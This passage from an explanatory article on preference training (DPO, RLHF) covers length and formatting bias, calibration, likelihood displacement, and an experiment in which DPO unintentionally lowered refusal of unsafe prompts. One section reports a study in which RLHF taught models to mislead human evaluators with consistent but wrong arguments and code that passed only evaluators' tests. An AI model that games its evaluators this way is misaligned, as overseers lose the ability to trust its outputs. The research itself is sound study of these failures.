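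The team had the most trouble with safety. They first considered using human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the SFT model's own answers as the rejected ones. The SFT model gave the human-written refusals very low probability, and training towards them made the model refuse too much and forget other skills. The team instead used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to make the SFT model write the refusals itself, which avoided both problems. Self-written responses are not sufficient, though, since the failed attempt in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* also used them, with a small dataset.

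On Bilibili's internal test, which has a three-point scale, DPO raised the writing score from 2.469 to 2.593. Scores rose by 0.040 for open-ended questions, 0.035 for instruction following and 0.012 for mathematical reasoning, but fell by 0.095 for knowledge. Li and colleagues describe knowledge as essentially unchanged and open-ended answers as improved, although the drop in knowledge is more than twice the gain in open-ended questions. With just over 300 prompts across five categories, differences this small may be due to chance, and only the gain in writing stands out at all. The team concludes that preference learning helps most where people can tell better answers from worse ones but cannot list what a right answer must contain. The Tülu 2 results fit that conclusion, but Bilibili's figures support it only weakly.

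### Does approval track correctness?

If people reliably preferred correct answers, a higher approval rate would mean a more accurate model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. All their experiments used reinforcement learning with PPO, not DPO.

In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version against a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was to write Python programs. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this because their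 evaluators, in a pilot study, had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
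| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, specialised reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly changed in any of the three. With the specialised reward model, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

The evaluators had not simply become careless, since on programming they spent slightly longer on the later outputs and wrote slightly more tests. Most of them got worse individually, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the averages. The outputs had changed. Arguments for a wrong answer had often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training, but afterwards they were consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs became harder to read and contained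 fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. Some passed every test an evaluator wrote but still failed many of the official ones.

Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so evaluators with three minutes could not check an argument against the whole passage. Even before the model's RLHF training, they were wrong on over 40% of questions. The experiment shows what happens when people judge answers they cannot fully check, and the effect might shrink with more time or better tools. Wen and colleagues note that public ratings often come from anonymous users who spend even less time, about a minute.

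A further experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers based the reward on the true answers, correctness did improve, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

DPO could go wrong in the same way, since a persuasive wrong answer can also be the chosen response in a pair. But PPO, unlike ordinary DPO, samples fresh responses during training, which can turn up new ways to persuade. Wen and colleagues did not test how strong the effect is under DPO.

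### Confidence after preference training

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model was well calibrated on MMLU questions before post-training and noticeably less so afterward. Post-training included both SFT and RLHF, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on preferences.

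The formula for the best policy shows why preferences could have this effect. Suppose a model's well-calibrated probabilities for the coat's full price are 0.7 for "$50" and 0.3 for "$48". Labellers favour "$50" by 1 point, so they pick it 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000, and the probability of "$50" rises to 0.99998. If hurried labellers favour "$48" by the same 1 point, the probability of that wrong answer rises from 0.3 to 0.9999. In both cases, a mild preference produces near certainty, and the probability now depends mostly on the strength of the preference and on β.

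Real training does not reach this optimum, so the distortion is usually smaller. A developer who uses the model's probabilities to decide when to pass a question to a person needs to measure calibration again after the preference stage, on questions with known answers.

Training can also change how confident a model sounds. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people tend to approve flawed answers when they sound assertive. Where labellers do this, the model learns from the pairs to sound confident whether or not it has grounds to be. In the question-answering experiments, training the model also led evaluators to mark more wrong answers as correct with 100% confidence.

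## Length, formatting and wording (2023 onward)

Preference training can change how confident a model's answers sound, how long they are, how often they use lists and bold type, and which words keep coming up, without adding to the model's knowledge. These features of style change more easily than content, partly because of the training data and partly because of the loss function.

In a large preference dataset, the facts differ from pair to pair. One pair concerns the price of a coat and the next the capital of Peru, so the updates they produce have little in common. The same differences in style recur across many pairs, so their effects add up. If the chosen response has more bullet points than the rejected one in 30,000 of 50,000 pairs and fewer in the other 20,000, the model gets a net push towards bullet points from 10,000 pairs. *Style-Debiased DPO* notes that training picks up any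 feature whose average differs between the chosen and the rejected responses, starting with the first update.

Length also affects the loss directly, because standard DPO does not divide a response's summed log-probability by its number of tokens, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) states. Suppose β is 0.1 and an update raises the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, their implicit rewards are 1.5 and 0.5. The margin is 1.0, even though the per-token change is the same in both responses. If the lengths are swapped, the same update gives a margin of −1.0.

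Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore overestimates the reward of long chosen responses and underestimates the reward of short ones, which trains models to be wordy. The algebra alone doesn't prove this, because a pair with a large margin also gets a smaller weight, σ(−margin), in later updates.

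Their experiment is more convincing. They drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B on each with DPO. The model averaged 49.7 across five standard tests before DPO, 51.0 after training on the longer chosen responses and 40.6 after training on the shorter ones. Training on the shorter ones also cut the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 37.2 to 6.0. The researchers then repeated that run with a loss that counts the same number of tokens in both responses. The average returned to 49.7 and the IFEval score rose to 33.9, so most of the damage came from the unequal token counts rather than the short answers.

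### How much longer the answers get

A small length difference between chosen and rejected responses can make a model's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues and on the Reddit summaries. The chosen dialogue replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β produced longer answers.

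The implicit reward was almost unrelated to length on the training pairs, but length accounted for between 30% and 46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. A developer who checked only the preference data for length bias would therefore have missed most of it.

Much of the growth in length came within the first tenth of a pass through the dialogue data. By then, answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, had peaked. Length and KL divergence kept rising after that, but the win rate did not. Park and colleagues suspect that the early gain in win rate came largely from GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

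The size of the effect depends on the starting model. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports length increases of 10% to 40%. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, DPO raised Tülu 2 13B from 262 tokens per answer to 372, while Llama 3 8B Instruct stayed at about 420, probably because Meta had already done preference training on it.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) used the Tülu 2 models to test how much of DPO's higher win rate is due to length. The researchers had GPT-4 write five sets of reference answers, from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words, and compared each model's answers with references of similar length.

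| Model size | Words per answer, before and after DPO | Win rate, ordinary AlpacaEval | Win rate, matched lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 billion | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13 billion | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70 billion | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

Measured in percentage points, 68% to 84% of the gain remained after matching answers by length. These percentages slightly overstate what remained, because the matched win rates start higher, where the same improvement adds more points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gains fell from 0.89 to 0.47, from 0.98 to 0.55 and from 0.85 to 0.57, so between half and two thirds remained. The matching is also rough, since answers of 210 and 390 words fall in the same band. Still, a good part of GPT-4's preference for the DPO models' answers was due to something other than length.

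Extra length is sometimes useful detail rather than padding. In a human study by Hu and colleagues, people preferred detailed GPT-4 answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time, but preferred concise answers to the ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time. When GPT-4 judged its own answers repeated three times, the repeated versions lost more often than they won, so repetition alone did not help. Correcting for length can therefore go too far. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate for the concise answers was 35.2%, more than three times the human figure of 10.8%.

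More recent judges differ in their length bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have declared a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. A team that changes the judge labelling its pairs may unintentionally reverse the length bias in its data.

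### Remedies for length

Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and then repeated the DPO derivation. The loss becomes

−log σ(margin + α · (length of chosen − length of rejected))

The length penalty has a plus sign because it accounts for part of the preference when the chosen response is longer, which leaves less for the model to learn from the pair. If α is 0.01 and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to σ(−1), or 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

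With the penalty, answers stayed close to the SFT model's length and win rates did not change significantly. The benefit was clearer when comparing runs with similar answer lengths. Penalised runs with a small β produced answers as long as those from unpenalised runs with a β of 0.5, but their win rates were up to about 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. A penalised model also kept improving through two passes over the dialogue data. By the end it outperformed the ordinary DPO model, while its answers were almost half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. These results come from one small model and two datasets of mostly short texts.

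The length penalty can hurt performance on harder tasks. *Every FLOP Counts*, a 2025 report on the Ling language models, found that plain DPO beat a length-regularised version, especially in mathematics and coding, where a good answer may need to be long. A single value of α penalises extra tokens in the same way whether they are padding or steps in the solution.

SamPO, the method of Lu and colleagues, instead equalises the number of tokens that count. If the chosen response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, it draws 100 of the 300 at random and computes the chosen response's implicit reward from those alone:

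margin = β · (sum of log-ratios over 100 sampled chosen tokens) − β · (sum of log-ratios over 100 rejected tokens)

A log-ratio here is the log of the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. In the earlier example, where every token gained 0.05, both implicit rewards are now 0.5 and the margin is zero. However, sampling discards information. If only one of the 300 tokens contains the right answer, it has a one in three chance of being sampled.

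A simpler correction is length-normalised DPO, used in *Limite 1B*, which divides each implicit reward by the length of its response. The DPO derivation then no longer holds exactly, because log Z(x) does not cancel when the two rewards are divided by different lengths.

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues published in 2024, also averages over tokens but drops the reference model:

−log σ(β · (average log-probability per chosen token) − β · (average log-probability per rejected token) − γ)

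The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Without a reference model, training needs less memory, but the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Lu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback with each method. The win rates are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Tülu 2 13B, win rate | Tokens per answer | Llama 3 8B Instruct, win rate | Tokens per answer |
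| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 10.0% | 262 | 22.9% | 421 |
| DPO | 15.0% | 372 | 23.2% | 422 |
| Length penalty | 13.4% | 250 | 27.4% | 377 |
| SimPO | 7.8% | 336 | 31.3% | 375 |
| SamPO | 17.6% | 339 | 32.0% | 375 |

SamPO did best on both models in a comparison run by its inventors. SimPO nearly matched it on Llama 3 but made Tülu 2 worse than before training, cutting that model's score on school mathematics from 40.6 to 29.6. The researchers kept most settings the same across methods, which may not have suited SimPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues tuned the settings of both SimPO and length-normalised DPO on one set of pairs. Across eleven tests, SimPO averaged 62.4 and DPO 63.4, both well above the starting model's 57.2.

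Training can also make replies too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogues, SimPO's replies averaged under 15 tokens, against 250 for DPO and 113 for SamPO. In one case, the chosen reply in the dataset offered to provide some links, but the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still rated the SimPO model's replies better than the SFT model's 79% of the time. SamPO doesn't always produce shorter text than DPO either, as its Reddit summaries averaged 70 tokens, against 54 for DPO.

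These remedies address only length, not other differences in style. *Style-Debiased DPO* tries to cancel the effect of style as a whole when the chosen response is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own. In about two thirds of its pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. A judge model separates these pairs from those with a real factual difference. Training then swaps the chosen and rejected labels on the style-only pairs and weights them so that the two groups' total effects on style cancel. For example, with two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, each swapped pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the effects are +2 and −2.

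This method improved the model's accuracy, while ordinary DPO with the same reference answers did not. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in both groups. Swapping the labels lowers the probability of the reference answers, including the token that ends them. As a side effect, the model repeated itself endlessly unless the loss ignored that token.

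### Three bold sections over two

Geng and colleagues studied what a model learns from a pair of chosen and rejected responses using a feature that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings. They added the sentence "Include bolded sections in your response." to prompts from the Tülu 3 SFT data, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered with an average of 5.9 sections.

For the training responses, the researchers had the same model write exactly two, three or nine sections and checked the count with a program. They trained copies of the model on 16,384 examples and counted the sections in answers to new prompts, none of which asked for a particular number.

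| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three sections over two went from writing about six sections to writing 81, although no training response had more than three. In one answer, to a question about graph theory, the number of bold sections rose from 5 to 89, and long stretches had nearly every word in bold.

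The controls rule out most other explanations. Training the model to imitate the same three-section responses lowered the number of headings from its usual six. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses lowered it almost to one. Pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged, so DPO does not add headings by itself. Imitation can also overshoot, as the nine-section run shows, but by much less.

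A preference pair pushes the model in a direction without setting a stopping point. When a response with three sections is chosen over one with two, the loss falls whenever the model's preference for more sections grows, and a pair with ten sections chosen over nine would push the same way. The shift is limited by the setting of β, by updates that weaken as the margin grows, and by the end of the data. To teach a model to write responses with about three sections, a developer would need some pairs in which three sections are chosen over two and others in which three are chosen over five.

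The researchers tuned the learning rate and β for each run, so an untuned run might have shown a smaller effect. They also used the length-normalised loss, which evidently does not prevent runaway formatting. In real datasets, unlike in this one, paired responses differ in more than the number of headings, and the chosen response sometimes has fewer.

### Lists, bold type and favourite words

Whether a real dataset favours more formatting depends on who labels it. Soumik also gave the five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation chatbots use for headings, lists and bold type. On the same scale as for length, where zero means no bias, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B +0.40. GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. For every judge except Llama, the bias towards markdown was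 larger than any bias towards longer or shorter answers.

On 30 of the pairs, the four biased judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time on average. The markdown versions might have been easier to read, but the judges favored them much more than the people did, though the sample is small. If one of those judges labels a dataset, markdown will be more common among the chosen responses than it would be if people had labeled them, and DPO will amplify that preference.

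Such preferences carry over to the trained model. Geng and colleagues labelled the same responses in two ways, by always choosing the larger model's response and by using GPT-4o as the judge. After DPO, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer on average.

Emojis, opening compliments and overused words such as "delve" can spread in the same way, even when labellers prefer them only slightly. Suppose a model is equally likely to open an answer in either of two ways, and labellers prefer one of them 55% of the time, a gap of 0.20 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. With β at 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured opening by e^2, or about 7.4, so its share of answers rises from 50% to 88%. A reader would notice the repetition only after seeing many answers.

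Patterns like these can also come from SFT, particularly when another chatbot wrote the examples. To show that the preference stage caused them, one has to compare the model with its own SFT version on the same prompts.

The same arithmetic implies a loss of variety. If labellers had no preference between the two openings, the best policy would keep each at 50%, but even a slight preference concentrates probability on one of them.

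Less variety in a model's text need not mean fewer ways of solving a problem. Olmo 3 Think 7B, a reasoning model from late 2025, had lower entropy after DPO than after SFT, meaning its probabilities were more concentrated on a few options at each step. But when its developers sampled up to 32 attempts at each of a set of competition mathematics problems, the DPO version was more likely than the SFT version to produce at least one correct answer. This result is reassuring for problems with a checkable answer, but it provides little evidence about requests such as ten different story ideas, where the user wants variety.

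### When the prompt asks for a format

A model that habitually uses bullet points will not necessarily use exactly four when asked. The habit appears in responses to almost any prompt, whereas following requests requires the model to adapt its response to each prompt. Training that strengthens the habit can even make the model worse at following some requests, such as one for a single plain paragraph.

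IFEval measures the second ability, with instructions such as a word limit or a required format. IFBench also measures it, but with kinds of instruction less likely to have appeared in training. Olmo 3 Think 7B was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning in which a program checked the responses. Each cell gives the scores after those three stages. The Instruct model answers without long reasoning and was trained on different data.

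| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.8 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 |

DPO slightly lowered both scores for the Think model and slightly raised them for the Instruct model. Repeated runs of IFEval typically differ by a little under a point, so the Think model's two-point drop is probably real.

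Nobody checked whether each chosen response in the Think model's pairs had obeyed its prompt. The pairs still seemed likely to help, because the chosen responses came from a model that scores 87.4 on IFEval and the rejected ones from a much smaller model that scores 62.3. But the two models' responses differed in many other ways, and any signal about word limits was mixed in with those differences.

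The reinforcement learning stage had no such competition on its instruction-following prompts. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every constraint in the prompt (up to five) and 0 otherwise. IFEval tests some of the same kinds of constraints, so part of the 12-point gain on IFEval may come from training on them. The 13-point gain on IFBench is better evidence of a general improvement.

A response can obey every constraint and still be a poor answer, so a reward for obeying constraints does not fully measure quality. When the Olmo 3 developers trained only on IFEval-style prompts, AlpacaEval scores fell as IFEval scores rose. Mixing in other prompts, including chat prompts scored by an LLM judge, kept AlpacaEval scores high and preserved the gain on IFEval.

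## Why the chosen response can become less likely (2024 onward)

During DPO training, the chosen response often becomes less likely even while the loss falls. This effect is visible only in the log-probabilities, unlike extra length or headings, which anyone can notice by reading the model's answers.

In the earlier worked example, with β at 0.1, training raised the log-probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected response. Now suppose training lowers both.

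| Outcome | Chosen | Rejected | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | −40 → −38 | −38 → −46 | 0.2 and −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| Second | −40 → −42 | −38 → −50 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The margin and the loss are the same in both outcomes, but in the second the chosen response is about seven times less likely than before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) state this more generally in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any policy made by multiplying the probabilities of all the responses in the data by the same factor and giving the remaining probability to any other responses. Counting the pairs that the model ranks correctly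 doesn't reveal the drop either because, as Wills and colleagues note, both responses can lose probability while their ratio moves the right way.

The fall in the chosen response's probability may not matter in itself. A response with a log-probability of −40 has a probability of about four in a billion billion, so hardly any user would have seen that exact response anyway. It matters more which responses gain the probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose.

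### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

In their simplest experiment, each model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. After SFT on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt with one pair of answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

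| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "Yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", other forms of "No" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
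| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |

Some of these changes were trivial, since "Yes" with a leading space is a different token from "Yes" without one. But when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings, words with the opposite meaning often gained the most probability.

The chosen response can become less likely because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and stores another list for each token. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Higher scores mean higher probabilities. Training raises the score of "No" relative to "Never" by moving the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" list minus the "Never" list.

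Suppose each token's list has two numbers, one for yes against no and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (2, 0), "No" at (−2, 0) and "Never" at (−3, 1). If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference between their lists is (1, −1). Moving the hidden embedding by that much lowers the score of "No" by 2 and the score of "Never" by 4, but raises the score of "Yes" by 2. "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" rises relative to both. This happens because most of what the two negative words share cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder points towards "Yes". Real lists have thousands of entries, and training also changes the token lists.

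For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = (sum of chosen embeddings) · (sum of rejected embeddings) − (sum of chosen embeddings) · (sum of chosen embeddings)

The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add operation. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and the theory then predicts a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen one. To test this, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO separately on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell further in sets with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall.

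### Training for refusals and getting fewer

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, sampled two responses to each from the model being trained, and had a judge model label each response as a refusal or not. They always chose a refusal over a non-refusal, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same kind.

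After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals of held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts, even though the training was not meant to make the models more compliant.

The models already refused most of these requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both sampled responses were refusals. Training on such a pair is like training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of the chosen one, and compliant answers become more likely. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals were not the cause. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate.

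When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, DPO raised the refusal rate. These pairs more often paired a refusal with a non-refusal. The researchers adjusted CHES for length in this filter because the plain score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer. Filtering on the plain score would have kept mostly pairs in which the chosen response was longer, which would have encouraged longer answers.

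### Coupled gradients and squeezing

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculated what one small DPO update does to each response. Write g₊ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g₋ for that of the rejected one. The update moves the parameters in the direction g₊ − g₋, so, up to a shared positive factor,

change in log π(chosen | x) ≈ g₊·g₊ − g₊·g₋

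change in log π(rejected | x) ≈ g₊·g₋ − g₋·g₋

The product g₊·g₋ appears in both lines. It is large when an update that raises one response would also raise the other. Suppose that g₊·g₊ is 4 and g₋·g₋ is 9. If g₊·g₋ is 2, the chosen response gains 2 and the rejected one loses 7. If it is 5, the chosen response loses 1 and the rejected one loses 4. The gap grows in both cases. If the 4 and the 9 are swapped and g₊·g₋ stays at 5, both responses rise. Yuan and colleagues observed that the rejected gradient was often larger, which makes it more likely that both responses fall.

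They traced the coupling to shared text in an experiment where GPT-2 small classified the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen one became more likely. When both continued with the word "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and it fell further when the shared ending was longer. A shared ending, unlike a shared opening, doesn't cancel out of the margin, because it follows different words in each response. Training raises the probability of "sentiment" after "Positive" and lowers it after "Negative", but the model represents those two contexts similarly, so each change also affects the other. They assume that the model gives the shared words a higher probability after the chosen word than after the rejected one. Less probable words have larger gradients, so the decrease outweighs the increase.

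*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines what happens when the rejected response is already unlikely. Pushing down one token at a given position raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and an update of size 1 pushes down the last. The new probabilities are 0.890, 0.087, 0.021 and 0.002. The most probable token gained 0.09, nearly all of it from the two middle tokens, which were not rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down the most probable token instead would have raised the other three.

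Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. Chosen responses, rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely, while probability shifted to the tokens the model rated highest. The log-probability of the top-rated token, summed over every position in the chosen response, rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes over the data. A sequence of top-rated tokens is not necessarily a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

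In all three explanations, training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of other responses, and nothing in the loss prevents this. Razin and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to similarity between responses inside the model. Ren and Sutherland attribute it to the function that turns scores into probabilities, which can take probability even from unrelated responses. These causes can operate together, and Ren and Sutherland write that their conclusions agree well with those of Razin and colleagues.

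Yuan and colleagues' theory predicts that training on a one-token pair will work as intended, but training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" did not. The conflict may be only apparent, because their proof holds the hidden embeddings fixed, and Razin and colleagues attribute much of the problem to changes in those embeddings. The number of pairs also matters. Kim and colleagues found that one update on one pair made the chosen response more likely, while one update on a whole dataset made many chosen responses less likely.

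### Ways to protect the chosen response

The most direct remedy adds an imitation term, the SFT loss on the chosen response:

DPO loss − λ log π(chosen | x)

The constant λ sets the weight of this term. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, although filtering the pairs raised refusals more. Pang and colleagues found that a similar term also improved accuracy in mathematics.

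The extra term that raises the probability of the chosen response can also raise that of the rejected one. In the example with products of 4, 9 and 5, giving the chosen gradient 1.5 times the weight changes the chosen log-probability by +1 and the rejected one by −1.5, as intended. Giving it twice the weight changes them by +3 and +1, so both responses become more likely. The term also trains the model to imitate a chosen response that was only the better of two, such as the friendly answer that priced the coat at $48.

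DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has fallen below its reference probability:

−log σ(margin − λ · max(0, log π_ref(chosen | x) − log π(chosen | x)))

In the second outcome at the start of this section, the chosen log-probability has fallen by 2. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 1.0, which cancels the margin and returns the loss to 0.693. The first outcome incurs no penalty and keeps its loss of 0.313. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries with a range of losses, the chosen log-probability rose under DPO-Positive and under losses with an imitation term, and tended to fall under DPO. The penalty applies only to the exact text of the chosen response, so other good answers to the same prompt can still lose probability.

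Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push against the rejected response instead, by multiplying its implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

−log σ(implicit reward of chosen − f · implicit reward of rejected)

With f at 0.75, the second outcome has a loss of 0.403 instead of 0.313, because lowering the rejected response now reduces the loss less. The drawback is a smaller margin. Yang and colleagues proved that, for a single update, the effects on the chosen probability and on a smoothed measure of correct ranking are both proportional to 1 − f. When they tested an SFT version of Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, lowering f had a positive effect on the chosen probability in 71.4% of pairs and a negative effect on the ranking measure in 81.7%, so they recommend keeping f close to 1. Some pairs in that dataset are nearly identical. In one, both responses say that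 Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and one adds that Dan is the protagonist.

Filtering by similarity doesn't change the loss, but it discards data. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues could keep up to about 15% of the pairs. When they kept more, refusals fell again. Filtering can also remove pairs whose responses are similar for a good reason, such as two solutions that differ only at the mistake.

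Ren and Sutherland proposed SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely when DPO begins, which should reduce squeezing. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse, winning 47% of comparisons with one prepared in the usual way. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) compared several remedies on Pythia-410M, using 5,000 of Anthropic's dialogue pairs. Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected term by a factor that shrinks as the rejected response becomes less probable, so the downward push weakens where squeezing is worst. Two other methods, IPO and Cal-DPO, set a target for the margin or the implicit reward, which discourages it from growing indefinitely. The table shows changes in log-probability from the SFT model. The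 gap is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, not multiplied by β.

| Method | Gap | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

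DPO-Shift barely helped here, and SFT on both responses did not make the chosen ones more likely. The model is very small, and other settings might have suited these methods better. The two methods that did make the chosen responses more likely ended with a gap between chosen and rejected responses just over half as wide as DPO's. Mouiche and Bahi argue that a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean weaker learning, because DPO widened its gap while lowering the likelihood of nearly everything else it was measured on.

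### Harmless falls and harmful ones

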